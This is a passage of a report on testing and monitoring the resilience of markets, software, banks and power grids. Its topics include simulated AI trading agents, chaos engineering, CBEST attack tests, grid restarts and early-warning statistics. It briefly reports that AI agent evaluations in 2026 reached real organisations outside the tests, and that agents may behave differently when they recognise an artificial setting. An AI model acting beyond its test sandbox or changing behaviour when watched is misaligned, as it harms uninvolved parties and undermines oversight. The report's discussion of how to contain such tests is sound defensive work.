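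Feedback is the weakest of the three. Meng and Chen derive it from how long prices stay away from estimates of companies' value, and they acknowledge that investors who learn gradually would produce the same pattern. If the true figure were zero, the index would be zero and their model would predict no amplification, however similar the models were, although similar models could still make prices more volatile.

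The paper also includes intraday figures for past crashes, such as how fast prices fell in August 2024. The model generated those figures, so they aren't independent evidence that the model is right.

In the simulation of 500 institutions, slowing down trading made extreme losses worse because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones couldn't replace them. This result is worth testing elsewhere. The flash crash gives some reason to take it seriously, since the withdrawal of automated buyers made that crash worse. But the five-second pause that day applied to everyone and came shortly before the recovery, so the simulation doesn't show that all delays are harmful.

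### Keeping tests away from real systems

Agents that use computers and networks can do much more harm than agents that can only name a trade in a simulated market. In 2026, evaluations of AI agents affected real organisations outside the tests. Testers therefore need to treat the barrier between a test and outside systems as a safety system and check it before the first run.

Even a good barrier may fail during a long series of tests. If it has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in each run, the chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs is 26%. This calculation understates the risk if every run depends on the same network setting, because one mistake in that setting can expose them all. Testers can reduce the risk by using separate barriers that don't share settings and by keeping working passwords out of the test. They should also regularly send harmless requests to the outside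 world to confirm that the barrier blocks them, much as test alarms would have exposed the silent failure in Ohio. Any connection that gets through should trigger an automatic shutdown.

Isolation makes tests less realistic. An agent with no internet connection can't consult the sources it would use in normal use, and one that recognises an artificial setting may behave differently. Testers can make tests more realistic by building copies of outside services, but they should accept some loss of realism if the alternative puts an uninvolved organisation at risk. That organisation hasn't agreed to the test and may not know how to stop it.

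### From simulated to real markets

The experiments are good evidence that AI agents can herd, join runs and repeat errors under particular conditions. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a real market, because the results depend heavily on the agents' instructions and versions. For example, Claude 3.5 failed the colour test, but Claude 3.7, from the same company, did not. By late 2026 both were well behind the newest models, so Hansen and Lee's percentages are out of date as a description of what firms would use.

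Eight simulated traders taking turns also can't reproduce a market where thousands of firms compete within fractions of a second. Lopez-Lira's market runs in rounds because LLMs respond too slowly for continuous trading. A rush of selling that takes half an hour among LLMs could interact with programs that react in milliseconds, and testing either type of agent alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

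No real money was at stake, though this may matter less for an LLM's choices than for a person's. Hansen and Lee told their agents that the game's currency was worthless, and then that each unit was worth a million pounds, but the agents' decisions changed little. Real losses also have effects beyond the agent's own choices, however. Lenders demand more collateral, limits block further orders, and managers may switch the agent off. These responses can force a firm to sell even if its agent would have held on.

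Supervisors could get more relevant results by asking firms to enter the agents they use, with their actual instructions and limits, in a shared simulation. The simulation could build on the Bank of England's system-wide exercises. Supervisors could run each agent many times in the same scenario to see how much its decisions vary, which they can't do with a manager's written answer. Firms might object to revealing valuable instructions, or submit a more cautious agent than the one they use. To check for such substitutions, supervisors could replay a recent day of market stress and compare the submitted agent's trades with the firm's own records. They would also need to repeat the exercise after major updates, because a new model could behave quite differently under the same instructions.

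## Deliberate failures and attacks in live systems

Some organisations deliberately break or attack their own equipment while customers are using it. This can reveal connections that a simulation leaves out because its designers don't know about them, including any that everyone has forgotten. The organisations have to keep the damage small, which limits what they can learn.

### Breaking software in a controlled way

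In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) turned the approach behind Chaos Monkey into a controlled experiment. They worked at Netflix, where engineers changed the running software hundreds of times a day and could not build a full copy of it for testing.

Netflix's engineers first measure what customers experience by counting how many videos start playing each second, a number that varies predictably over the day. They then state a hypothesis, for example that people can still watch videos when the service that records where they stopped has failed. To test it, they cause that failure for a small group of users and compare them with a similar group that is unaffected.

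Suppose an online shop handles 10,000 payments a minute, of which 0.5% normally fail. Before each payment, the shop asks another service to check the customer's address. If no answer comes within one second, the shop should skip the check and take the payment. To test this, engineers delay the answers by two seconds for 1% of customers, chosen at random, and leave another 1% alone. Each group makes about 100 payments a minute, so in half an hour the engineers expect 3,000 payments and 15 failures in each. They stop early if the delayed group ever has 20 more failures than the undelayed group. Chance alone would trigger this in fewer than one experiment in 1,000.

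Suppose someone had set the waiting time to ten seconds instead of one. The shop waits for the slow answers, some payment pages time out first, and 20% of the delayed group's payments fail. The experiment stops after about a minute, when roughly 20 payments have failed. If the address service had slowed down for everyone, the shop would have lost 2,000 payments a minute.

Engineers compare the results with the untouched group so that they don't blame the delay for unrelated failures. If a card network has trouble during the experiment, for example, failures rise in both groups.

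The stopping rule works only if the count is up to date. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues report in *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) that Netflix's main monitoring data were typically five minutes old. In the shop, a five-minute lag would allow about 100 more failed payments before anyone stopped the experiment. Netflix therefore used a separate counter that sent results to the testing platform every second.

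Small problems are much harder to find. If the delay raised the shop's failure rate from 0.5% to 0.7%, the engineers would expect 21 failures instead of 15, a difference that chance often produces. Across the whole shop, the same increase would mean another 20 failed payments every minute. It could even come from every payment failing on one old phone app that accounts for 0.2% of sales. Netflix had this difficulty with rare brands of television. Its engineers could have included more of those customers in the experiment, but were reluctant to expose more of them to the fault.

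### What live experiments find

Failure-handling code rarely runs, so mistakes in it can stay hidden for years. Basiri and colleagues cite a study in which 92% of catastrophic system failures happened because software mishandled non-fatal errors.

Wrong timeouts are a common example. In one Netflix experiment, engineers added about 900 milliseconds to a program's calls to another service. The program had a fixed number of threads, each able to handle one call at a time, and soon all of them were waiting. For example, ten threads can handle 200 calls a second if each call takes 50 milliseconds. An extra 900 milliseconds per call cuts that to about ten a second, so if 40 arrive each second, the program turns most of them away. If each thread gave up after 200 milliseconds, the program could still get through 50 a second. Netflix likewise solved the problem by shortening the timeout.

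A simulation could reproduce this if someone entered the right delay, timeout and number of threads. But a tester who knew to try that combination would already have suspected the problem. The live experiment used the system's actual settings.

Netflix's experiments also revealed forgotten dependencies. Some services mattered more to the business than their owners had intended, which became clear only when the engineers made them fail and the substitute response wasn't good enough. The engineers found other mistakes without an experiment, by displaying all the timeouts in one place. Some pairs were inconsistent; for example, a program might give up after one second on a call that could take four. An organisation that can't risk live tests could still make this kind of list.

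Live tests can also expose retry storms, in which repeated requests overload a system, but an experiment on 1% of traffic may be too small to start one. Suppose a shared database receives 10,000 requests a second, and programs try each failed request three times in total. A fault that affects 1% of requests raises the load to 10,200, which would barely affect the database, but one that affects all requests raises it to 30,000.

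Netflix partly avoids this problem by giving the test group its own servers. In an example from Basiri and colleagues, a service runs on 180 servers and the test group gets two. Those two handle only test traffic, so they come under about as much strain as all 180 would in a general failure. The databases behind them still serve everyone, though, so their load increases only slightly.

The type of fault matters as well as its size. Netflix once made a service return errors and found that the rest of the system coped. In a later incident, none of that service's servers were listed in the company's internal directory, a failure its testing tool could not simulate. The empty address record in Amazon's 2025 outage was a similar fault, and testing with database errors alone might not have prepared anyone for it.

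*Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026) describes a system at Uber that has injected faults during AI-driven tests of the company's apps every night since early 2024. The system found 23 weaknesses that Uber had not detected by other means, and engineers fixed 17 of them. Uber injected only faults that its apps should have survived, so each weakness meant that a safeguard didn't work as intended.

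These results are mostly companies' accounts of their own tools. They are good evidence that live experiments find real faults, because an engineer can reproduce and repair each one. The evidence that the experiments reduce outages is weak, because a company would have to compare its outages with those it would have had without the experiments. Companies whose experiments went badly also have little reason to publish.

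Reviews of the field don't fill this gap. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 practitioner sources, 32 of which came from vendors' websites. A broader review, *Chaos Engineering* (2024), lists 16 sources that discuss how quickly a system recovers as a measure of quality, but only four that discuss whether the tests produce useful findings.

Many practitioners also avoid experimenting on the live system, which is the riskiest part of the method. Only 16 of the 50 sources in Fossati and colleagues' review treat it as a main concept, while 35 stress limiting the damage. Several recommend using a realistic copy instead. A copy is safer, but it can include only the dependencies its designers know about.

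Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2025), in *Chaos Engineering in the Wild*, studied 1,275 public software projects that use chaos engineering tools and found 2,410 injected faults. About 45% were network faults and 30% shut down a machine or program, but fewer than 3% were faults in the application itself. The failures at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike came from errors in the software's own logic, which cutting a connection or stopping a server would probably not have revealed. About a third of the projects belonged to individuals, so the results may not reflect how large companies test in private.

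### Authorised attacks on banks

Unlike random faults, attackers look for a system's weakest point. Since 2014, UK regulators have used a scheme called CBEST, in which banks and other important financial firms hire specialists to attack their systems. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires the specialists to test live systems unless there are legal or ethical obstacles.

The regulator and the firm first agree which services to target. One specialist company studies who might attack the firm and how. Another acts out those attacks, trying to reach agreed targets called "flags". Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test, so its security staff respond as they would to a real intruder. The process takes 9 to 12 months on average, including about 14 weeks for planning, carrying out and reviewing the attacks.

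If the attackers make slow progress, the firm may help them past an obstacle so that they can test the defences behind it. This is a sensible use of limited time, since a real attacker could keep trying for years. But reaching a flag therefore doesn't always show that an outsider could have done so without help.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, published in January 2026, draws on 13 assessments. The attackers exploited weak passwords, passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets or shared folders, and systems that lacked security updates. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Some firms gave accounts more access than they needed, or failed to separate important systems from one another, so an attacker who got into one could move to the next. Poorly adjusted monitoring let some attacks go unnoticed in their early stages.

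A questionnaire would probably have missed several of these weaknesses. A firm can truthfully report that it has a strict password policy while an employee keeps the passwords in an unprotected spreadsheet. The same firms' self-assessed scores for handling information about threats exceeded their targets in every category. Those scores cover only part of security, but they show that a firm can be well informed about attackers and still leave basic gaps.

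The Bank counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. It didn't say how many attempts failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate, and it didn't say how many of the 13 firms had each weakness. The sample is also small. A weakness found in none of the 13 firms could still exist in about a fifth of similar firms, assuming the regulators chose the 13 at random.

In Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, Carl Hunt of the consultancy Beyond Blue calls the assessments "limited" and "point in time", and notes that many of the weaknesses have persisted for years. His firm sells advice on resilience, but the objection is reasonable because a bank that updates its software every week will have changed it dozens of times by the end of a nine-month assessment.

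Different firms may take part in CBEST each year, so the recurring weaknesses don't prove that it fails to improve security. A better check would be to attack the same firms again two years later and count how many of the old attack routes still work. The regulators supervise each firm's repairs and advise firms to check that a repair has reduced the risk, not only that it is in place.

### Restarting a grid and testing new equipment

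Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls, so they can't start when the grid has no power. Restarting the grid, known as a black start, begins with a generator that can start without outside power. Operators use it to energise a nearby line, start other power stations and reconnect customers in small blocks. According to the IET's *Renewables can re-power energy network in face of total failure, test shows*, Britain has never had to restart its whole grid this way, so trials are the main direct evidence that it could.

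The plan for restarting Great Britain's electricity grid has traditionally relied on large power stations. In a trial in Galloway, Scotland, engineers tried smaller ones instead. They isolated a local network from the main grid, and a hydroelectric generator then started by itself, energised the network and powered up turbines at two wind farms. The operator, NESO, describes the result as a stable "power island" in *World-first trial brings renewables one step closer to restarting GB's electricity grid*.

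Small islands are difficult to control because they have so little stored energy. A report on the project's live trials by NESO (2022) includes tests in which the load changed by 4.6 megawatts in one step. Suppose the generators on an island store 40 megawatt-seconds of energy. By the formula for the first moments after a loss, adding 4.6 megawatts of demand makes the frequency fall by

50 × 4.6 / (2 × 40) = 2.9 hertz per second.

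On a grid that stores 160,000 megawatt-seconds, the same step lowers the frequency by less than a thousandth of a hertz per second. Operators restarting a grid therefore have to reconnect customers in blocks small enough for the generators to keep up, and a trial shows how large those blocks can be.

NESO reports that in a later trial at Redhouse, also in Scotland, engineers restored part of the network by hand using a large battery, then repeated the work with an automatic controller and a solar farm. ESIG's *Aug Webinar QA* (2023) adds that they reconnected this restored section to the main grid but did not test separating it from the grid to run as an island. That separation matters more for keeping a small area supplied while the surrounding grid collapses than for restarting a dead network.

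Other difficulties are hard to include in any planned trial. When power returns after a long blackout, fridges and heaters all switch on together, so demand is higher than before the blackout. The telephones that crews use to coordinate may have run out of power, and staff may have been awake all night.

Engineers also test new equipment before it enters normal service, which they call commissioning. For example, they may disconnect a generator while it is producing power to check that it doesn't spin too fast, or feed a false fault signal to a protective relay to see whether it opens the right switch. These tests can catch wrong settings and crossed wires before they do much harm. Engineers usually use them to check the equipment itself more than its effect on everyone else. A data centre passes if its engineers cut the supply once and the back-up power takes over. That test would not reveal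 the response to repeated dips that surprised grid operators in Virginia, or what happens to the grid when many sites leave it at once.

Nobody can responsibly cause a full cascade to test the effect on the whole grid. At the speed of the cascade in Spain, an operator would have had 24 seconds to stop such a test. A blackout endangers people who depend on medical equipment, traffic signals and heating, and can damage machinery that takes months to replace. The test would also provide little information, because one cascade follows one path from one starting state, and the next might follow another. Engineers learn more for the risk they take by testing the equipment in parts, recording small disturbances, and using both to correct a simulation of a full cascade.

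### When the test causes the failure

The main objection to live testing is that it can cause the failure it is meant to prevent, as the safety test at Chernobyl helped to do. Netflix's engineers accept that every experiment carries this risk, so they run automated experiments only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when colleagues are at work to respond. Concurrent experiments together may affect no more than 5% of traffic in any region, and none may run while Netflix is moving traffic away from a region in trouble. The automatic stop ends any experiment that harms too many customers.

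Each safeguard has a drawback. Most people probably don't watch films during office hours, so the experiments miss some of the busiest periods, when the margin is smallest. The automatic stop was prone to false alarms because a single faulty device could produce a long run of errors. The engineers had to raise its error threshold substantially, which allows more harm before an experiment stops. Netflix's software does not generate experiments that it rates as unsafe, for example when a service has no substitute response. This protects customers but leaves some of the most dangerous failures untested.

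If the test starts a metastable failure, the damage may continue after the engineers stop the fault. They therefore need a way to reduce the load as well as a way to end the experiment, and they should try out the load reduction before injecting any faults. The limit on traffic can also fail if a bug causes the program that selects 1% of customers to select all of them.

In a CBEST assessment, the firm's control group can order a halt at any time if it fears damage. This is slower than an automatic stop because a person has to notice the danger first. The attackers may also leave out attacks that flood a system with traffic, and may stop once they are able to destroy data. In that case, the test shows that an attacker could do the damage, but not whether the firm could recover from it. The ECB's recovery tests cover recovery, but banks know about them in advance.

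Few organisations have the numbers they need to judge whether the risk is worthwhile. If a company runs 5,000 experiments a year and one in 10,000 causes an outage as bad as an ordinary one, it should expect testing to cause one outage every two years. That is worthwhile if the resulting repairs prevent one outage a year, but not if they prevent one every five years. The company can count the outages it causes, but it has to estimate those it prevents, and the team that runs the tests has a reason to estimate high.

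Whether a live test is justified also depends on whom it might harm. A Netflix customer in an experiment might be unable to watch a film that evening, while a bank customer might miss a rent payment. Neither is likely to know about the test. A bank can reduce the harm by starting with its own employees' accounts or with payments that aren't due until the next day, though results from those payments may not apply to urgent ones.

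### Where the test has to stop

An organisation can usually break only what it owns. Netflix can't switch off an entire Amazon region, so it regularly practises for the loss of one by moving its own traffic elsewhere. This shows that Netflix can leave the region, but not what would happen if all of Amazon's other customers there left at the same time.

Suppose a cloud provider has three equal regions, each running at 70% of capacity, and one customer accounts for 5% of the load in each. When that customer practises leaving a region, the load on the other two rises to about 72% of capacity and nothing goes wrong. If the region really fails and all customers move at once, the load on the other two rises to 105% of capacity. So even if every customer has passed the exercise on a different day, all of them could still lose service in a real failure.

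CBEST has a similar limit, because each assessment covers one firm. Attacks through a supplier are among the most frequent scenarios, and the Bank notes that one breach at a supplier could affect many organisations at once. But a supplier takes part only if the firm arranges it. The testers also need permission for every system they touch, or they may break the law on computer misuse. Uninvited tests of someone else's system are attacks, including those that resulted from some AI evaluations in 2026.

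The Prudential Regulation Authority shares the general findings from CBEST and encourages firms to exchange information through an industry group. This helps each firm repair weaknesses that others have found, but it doesn't show what happens when several firms fail together. Joint live tests are harder to arrange because every firm would want the right to stop the test, no single control group could see all the systems, and rivals would learn about one another's weaknesses.

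A limited version should still be possible. Several banks that share a cloud provider could switch to their back-up arrangements in the same hour on a quiet Sunday, while the provider's normal service kept running so that they could switch back. They would find out whether they had all reserved the same spare capacity, but not whether they could switch after the normal service had failed, which is harder because the tools for switching may depend on that service.

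## Real-time monitoring and early-warning signals

A bank that switches to its back-up systems successfully in a test on a quiet Sunday could still fail to switch the following Friday, after a software update or a sudden rise in payments. Monitoring covers the time between tests. It is useful only if operators measure something that changes before a failure and still have time to act when they see the change.

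### Watching a power grid

Grid control rooms have long relied on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from equipment every 4 to 6 seconds (Silverstein and Follum, 2020, *High-Resolution, Time-Synchronized Grid Monitoring Devices*). This is fast enough to follow changes in demand, but it can miss an oscillation completely. If the voltage rises and falls once every four seconds and SCADA reads it at the same interval, each reading catches the same point in the swing and the voltage looks steady.

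Phasor measurement units (PMUs) report 30 to 60 times a second. They share an accurate clock, so engineers can line up readings from places hundreds of kilometres apart. PMUs have revealed oscillations between regions that nobody could have found with SCADA. They are still far from universal, though PJM's *Synchrophasor Technology* says that new power plants of 100 megawatts or more will have one.

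A PMU calculates the smooth wave that best fits its samples and reports only that wave. During a fault, the real waveform isn't smooth, so the readings become inaccurate, and some users find that their PMUs show a flat line afterwards. Routine switching can also look like a large jump in frequency. Other recorders keep the waveform itself, which takes at least 256 samples a second. A single channel at that rate produces 22 million readings a day, compared with about 17,000 from SCADA at one reading every five seconds. Most of these recorders therefore save data only when a preset trigger goes off.

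Engineers can set recording triggers only for events they have thought of. In August 2016, during the Blue Cut wildfire in California, 1,200 megawatts of solar generation disconnected or briefly stopped producing after faults on transmission lines. Nobody knew that solar plants could respond this way, so recorders triggered by the faults didn't fully capture the disconnections. Once engineers knew what to look for, they found ten more such events within six months. Silverstein and Follum want some recorders to run continuously at key points on the grid. Most of that data would never be used, but engineers could go back to it after an unexpected event.

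Sensors cover only part of a grid, so control rooms use a state estimator to fill the gaps and find faulty meters. Suppose the meters at a substation show 100 units coming in and 62 and 48 going out on two lines. At least one meter must be wrong, because 110 units can't leave if only 100 arrive. If the estimator gives the three meters equal weight, it changes each reading by about 3.3 units, to 103.3, 58.7 and 44.7, so that the flows balance. If a meter at the far end of the first line reads 52, the 62 reading is probably wrong, and the estimator can discard it.

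North American rules require grid operators to assess the state of their grid every 30 minutes. According to *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), in practice they do so every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if the software fails to find a solution. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) describes one such case, in which a state estimator failed for 37 minutes and stopped the contingency analysis that depends on it. The operators still had their SCADA readings, and the regional coordinator's estimator kept running.

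NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a later case in which contradictory data feeds disabled the state estimator. The operators switched to a simpler calculation based on the share of a line's flow that moves to other lines when it goes out. Both control rooms had a fallback that didn't depend on the failed program.

A newer type of estimator uses PMU data and can serve as another fallback. Farrokhifard (2025), in a presentation for the manufacturer GE Vernova, describes one that updates its estimate as fast as the PMUs send data and doesn't need the control room's main system. The utility American Electric Power has installed such an estimator, and Silva Saravia (2022) explains that it also covers some substations without PMUs. It can calculate conditions at a substation next to a PMU, but not at one far from any PMU.

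### Watching orders and software

Exchanges receive every order, change and cancellation as a message, so they can record each one rather than sample at intervals. Surveillance staff can see buyers withdrawing, or one trader repeatedly placing and cancelling large orders. But the order book contains only what traders have chosen to show. A pension scheme's standing instruction to sell when prices fall doesn't appear until the scheme sends the order, and a buyer whose order is visible now may cancel it a moment later.

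An exchange also sees only its own market. US regulators set up the Consolidated Audit Trail to combine orders from all the stock and options exchanges. Because they designed it to receive firms' reports the next morning, they can use it to investigate a crash but not to stop one.

Software engineers usually collect counts of requests, errors and delays every 10 to 60 seconds, and keep a detailed record of only a small sample of requests. The average delay may look acceptable even when many users face long waits. If a service answers 99% of requests in 50 milliseconds and 1% in ten seconds, the average is about 150 milliseconds. But if each web page needs 100 answers from that service, 63% of pages will take at least ten seconds to load.

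| Source | Typical rate | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCADA | Every 2–10 seconds | Gradual changes in flow and voltage | Fast oscillations |
| PMU | 30–60 times a second | Oscillations, and differences between distant places | The true waveform during a fault |
| Waveform recorder | 256 times a second or more | Faults and very fast disconnections | Events that don't set off its trigger |
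| State estimator | Every few minutes | Flows without a meter, and faulty meters | Changes between runs, and errors in the grid model |
| Order book | Every message | Disappearing buyers and suspicious cancellations | Traders' holdings and orders they haven't sent |
| Software counters | Every 10–60 seconds | Load, errors and delays | Wrong answers, and faults that affect few users |

### Grey failure

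Many monitors are good at detecting that a component has stopped. However, *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) attributes most major breakdowns in cloud services to grey failures, in which components keep running but work badly. The paper draws on experience at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Its examples include network equipment that randomly loses some data and storage that works intermittently (quoted in Colyer, 2017).

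Huang and colleagues see "differential observability" as a key feature of gray failures: a fault affects the programs using a component, but the failure detector finds nothing wrong. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes a service that passes every check from inside its data centre while an overloaded firewall has kept customers out for an hour. The checks are accurate but miss the problem because they don't pass through the firewall.

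Spare equipment can make grey failures more common. StorageMojo's *How high redundancy can hurt availability* (2017) highlights this point from the paper. Suppose each network switch has a 1% chance of being in a grey state. With five switches, at least one is faulty 5% of the time, and with 50 switches, 40% of the time. The network would route traffic around a switch that stopped completely, but it keeps sending traffic to a grey switch because the switch still appears to work. When one of the 50 switches is faulty and a request involves 100 servers, each reached through a randomly chosen switch, 87% of requests pass through the faulty switch at least once.

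Engineers therefore need to measure success from the user's side and compare it with what the component reports about itself. They should also break the figures down. If one of 50 network routes stops working, overall success falls only to 98%, which may not set off an alarm, but a separate count for each route shows one at zero. Li and Huang (2024) still attribute the major breakdowns to gray failure in *Gray Failure*, a talk with further cases from Azure.

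### AI services that get worse quietly

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that AI makes grey failure "the normal case rather than the exception". In the paper's example, a firm uses a model to decide who gets credit and gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model scores every application on time, so every measure of availability looks good, but its scores become less accurate for the people now applying. A rule that counts only hours of downtime would record no failure.

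Shelby recommends monitoring a model's inputs and the calibration of its outputs, and deciding beforehand how much miscalibration counts as a failure. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens. If it gives a group of borrowers a 5% chance of default and 9% of them default, it is badly calibrated. The firm may need a year to discover this, because borrowers rarely default in the first month. Inputs give a faster signal. If the share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 30% in a month, the firm knows at once that its applicants have changed, but not yet whether the scores are wrong.

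In 2025, users noticed a decline in the quality of Anthropic's Claude models before the company did. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three infrastructure bugs that intermittently worsened answers between August and early September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes requests sent to the wrong servers, odd characters in the output, and a system that chose weaker responses too often. According to the company's status page, which Willison (2025) quotes, one bug affected a small percentage of requests to one model from 5 August to 4 September. Anthropic admitted that it took too long to notice the problems.

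A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect in an overall score. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are normally good, but a bug cuts that to 45% for 1% of requests. The overall share of good answers falls to 89.55%, and engineers would have to check about 35,000 answers for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If all the affected requests go through one group of servers, and the engineers score that group separately, they need only about 20 answers, because they would expect 18 good ones and get about nine.

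A firm that rents a model usually can't see which servers handle its requests, but it can send the same set of questions with known answers every hour and check whether the model's responses change. These questions serve the same purpose as the regular test alarm that FirstEnergy lacked in 2003. They test only the kinds of question in the set, so the firm still needs to check a random sample of real answers.

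### Slower recovery near a tipping point

All the measurements described so far require someone to know what a bad reading looks like. Some researchers hope to detect that a system is nearing its limit without knowing where that limit is. They look for critical slowing down, the tendency of a system near a tipping point to recover more slowly from small disturbances.

Let x(t) be how far the system is from its normal state at time t, such as the gap between a grid's frequency and 50 hertz. In a simple model,

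x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise,

where a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. If a is 0.5, only 3% of a disturbance remains after five steps. If a is 0.9, 59% remains. As a approaches 1, the system almost stops recovering.

The noise adds a new random disturbance at each step, with variance σ². Old disturbances fade while new ones arrive, so the variance V of x settles at the level where V = a²V + σ². This gives

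V = σ²/(1−a²).

The variance is 1.33σ² when a is 0.5, 5.26σ² when a is 0.9, and about 50σ² when a is 0.99. The correlation between successive readings equals a, so it rises too. An operator could in principle watch both statistics without a map of the system.

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) reviewed this work across ecosystems, climate and financial markets in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. They argued that very different systems behave alike near a tipping point, so the same statistics might warn of trouble in all of them. They also recognised that some abrupt changes come without these signals.

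In *Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012) found signs of slowing recovery in simulated power systems as these approached collapse, and in recordings from western North America before the grid there broke up on 10 August 1996. This is encouraging, but growing oscillations preceded the break-up, so it was a favourable case for a method that looks for poor recovery. In *Understanding Early Indicators of Critical Transitions in Power Systems From Autocorrelation Functions*, Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues (2014) found that the signs sometimes appear only very close to the transition. The variance of voltage gave a more consistent warning of voltage collapse.

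The statistics also require a lot of data. An estimate of a from 100 readings has a standard error of about 0.09 when a is 0.5, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 readings, the error falls to about 0.03, but if the system is changing quickly, the early readings no longer reflect its current state.

Many of the failures in earlier sections would probably have given no such signal. When the load on the ten parallel lines passes 90, recovery does not slow down, and the only change is in what would happen if a line were lost. The data centres in Virginia ran normally until the voltage dips reached their preset limit. Operators in Spain did see oscillations, but damped them before the collapse. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026), which summarises the expert panel's report, notes that one minute before the blackout there were no notable oscillations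 and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts. Calculations that morning had shown that the grid met the N-1 rule, according to Digital Substation.

### Error rates and selected cases

Researchers who propose an early-warning signal often test it on systems known to have collapsed. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed why this is misleading. They simulated systems that weren't approaching a tipping point but sometimes collapsed by chance, then examined only the runs that had collapsed. In those runs, the usual statistics gave false warnings more often than they should have. A chance series of large disturbances can make a system collapse and also raise its measured variance, so anyone who examines only collapsed systems will find what looks like a warning.

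*Quantifying limits to detection of early warning for critical transitions* (2012) criticises proposed early-warning methods for rarely including expected error rates. It calculates these rates for common indicators and finds that they can be high even under favourable assumptions. An indicator based on a model of the particular system does better, but the main attraction of the common indicators is that they don't need such a model.

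Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) looked for critical slowing down before major crashes over the past century in three US and two European share indices. The indices did not recover more slowly from disturbances before the crashes, and the researchers took this to suggest that financial meltdowns are not critical transitions. The variance did rise strongly before the crashes.

In the formula, if a stays at 0.5 but each random disturbance doubles in size, the variance rises from 1.33 to 5.33 times the original σ². Slowing that raised a from 0.5 to 0.9 would cause nearly the same increase. An operator who watches only the variance therefore can't tell whether a system is losing its ability to recover or being hit by larger disturbances. Guttal and colleagues think larger disturbances were behind the crashes. They still consider rising variance a possible warning, though one that can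 produce false alarms.

### The dispute over VPIN

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed a warning signal for markets, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading (VPIN). It divides trading into blocks of equal volume and estimates how much of each block came from buyers and how much from sellers. If a block of 1,000 contracts contains 700 purchases and 300 sales, the imbalance is 400, or 40%. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent blocks. A high value is meant to indicate that some traders know something the market makers don't. Market makers lose money to such traders, so they may withdraw and leave the market with too few buyers.

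In *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011), Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN had reached extreme levels before prices collapsed on 6 May 2010. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. By their calculation, the measure peaked after the crash and predicted volatility mainly because it rises mechanically with the amount of trading. Easley and colleagues replied that their critics had misrepresented the measure.

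Much of the argument over VPIN is about how to classify trades as purchases or sales. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so the classification depends on which of them started it. Easley and colleagues estimated this from price changes over short intervals, counting most of the volume as sales when the price fell, so a sharp fall in price raises their VPIN almost by construction. In a 2015 paper, Andersen and Bondarenko used more accurate records of who started each trade, and VPIN behaved in the opposite way. This is a serious problem for the claim that VPIN detects informed trading. A volatile market might still deserve a warning, but exchanges can measure volatility more simply.

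Researchers could test VPIN, or any similar signal, by fixing the formula and alarm level in advance, applying them to several years of new data, and publishing every alarm and every crash the signal missed. Both sides of the VPIN debate have studied the flash crash of May 6, 2010 in detail, but a single event can't show how often the alarm would be wrong.

### What a rare event does to an alarm

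Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous events and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. If an event happens once in 1,000 days, a million days contain 1,000 events, and the monitor catches 950 of them. It also gives 9,990 false alarms on the other 999,000 days. Only 950 of its 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

Operators would get an alarm about every three months and a correct one about every three years. There is a 40% chance that the first ten alarms are all false, and by then the staff may have stopped taking them seriously. Knight Capital's staff generally didn't read the emails that could have warned them in 2012, and a system that sends many useless messages encourages people to ignore them.

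Catching every event would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting false alarms to 0.1% of ordinary days would raise it to 49%. Checking more often also produces more false alarms. A monitor that runs every five minutes, with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, gives about three false alarms a day.

Requiring a second monitor to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If the second monitor is as accurate as the first and their errors are independent, about 90% of joint alarms are correct, although the pair catches only 90% of events. But if half of the first monitor's false alarms also set off the second, for instance because both use the same faulty sensor, only about 15% of joint alarms are correct.

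An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. In the earlier blackout example, disconnecting some customers at every warning was worthwhile if there were at most 412 warnings per blackout. This monitor gives about 12 alarms for each event it catches. Operators can also match their response to the strength of the evidence. After one alarm, they might postpone maintenance, stop software releases or call in extra staff. These steps cause little disruption and are easy to undo. They could hold off on more disruptive steps, such as disconnecting customers or halting trade, until a separate signal confirms the alarm, provided that signal arrives in time.

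### From alarm to action

According to Anderson and colleagues, people in a power grid's control room do most of their work by talking. Operators agree on actions with field crews and other control rooms, and repeat instructions back to avoid mistakes. Sometimes a crew has to drive to a substation and turn a crank. Under the rules, operators have up to 15 minutes to correct the most serious violations, those that could lead to instability or a cascade.

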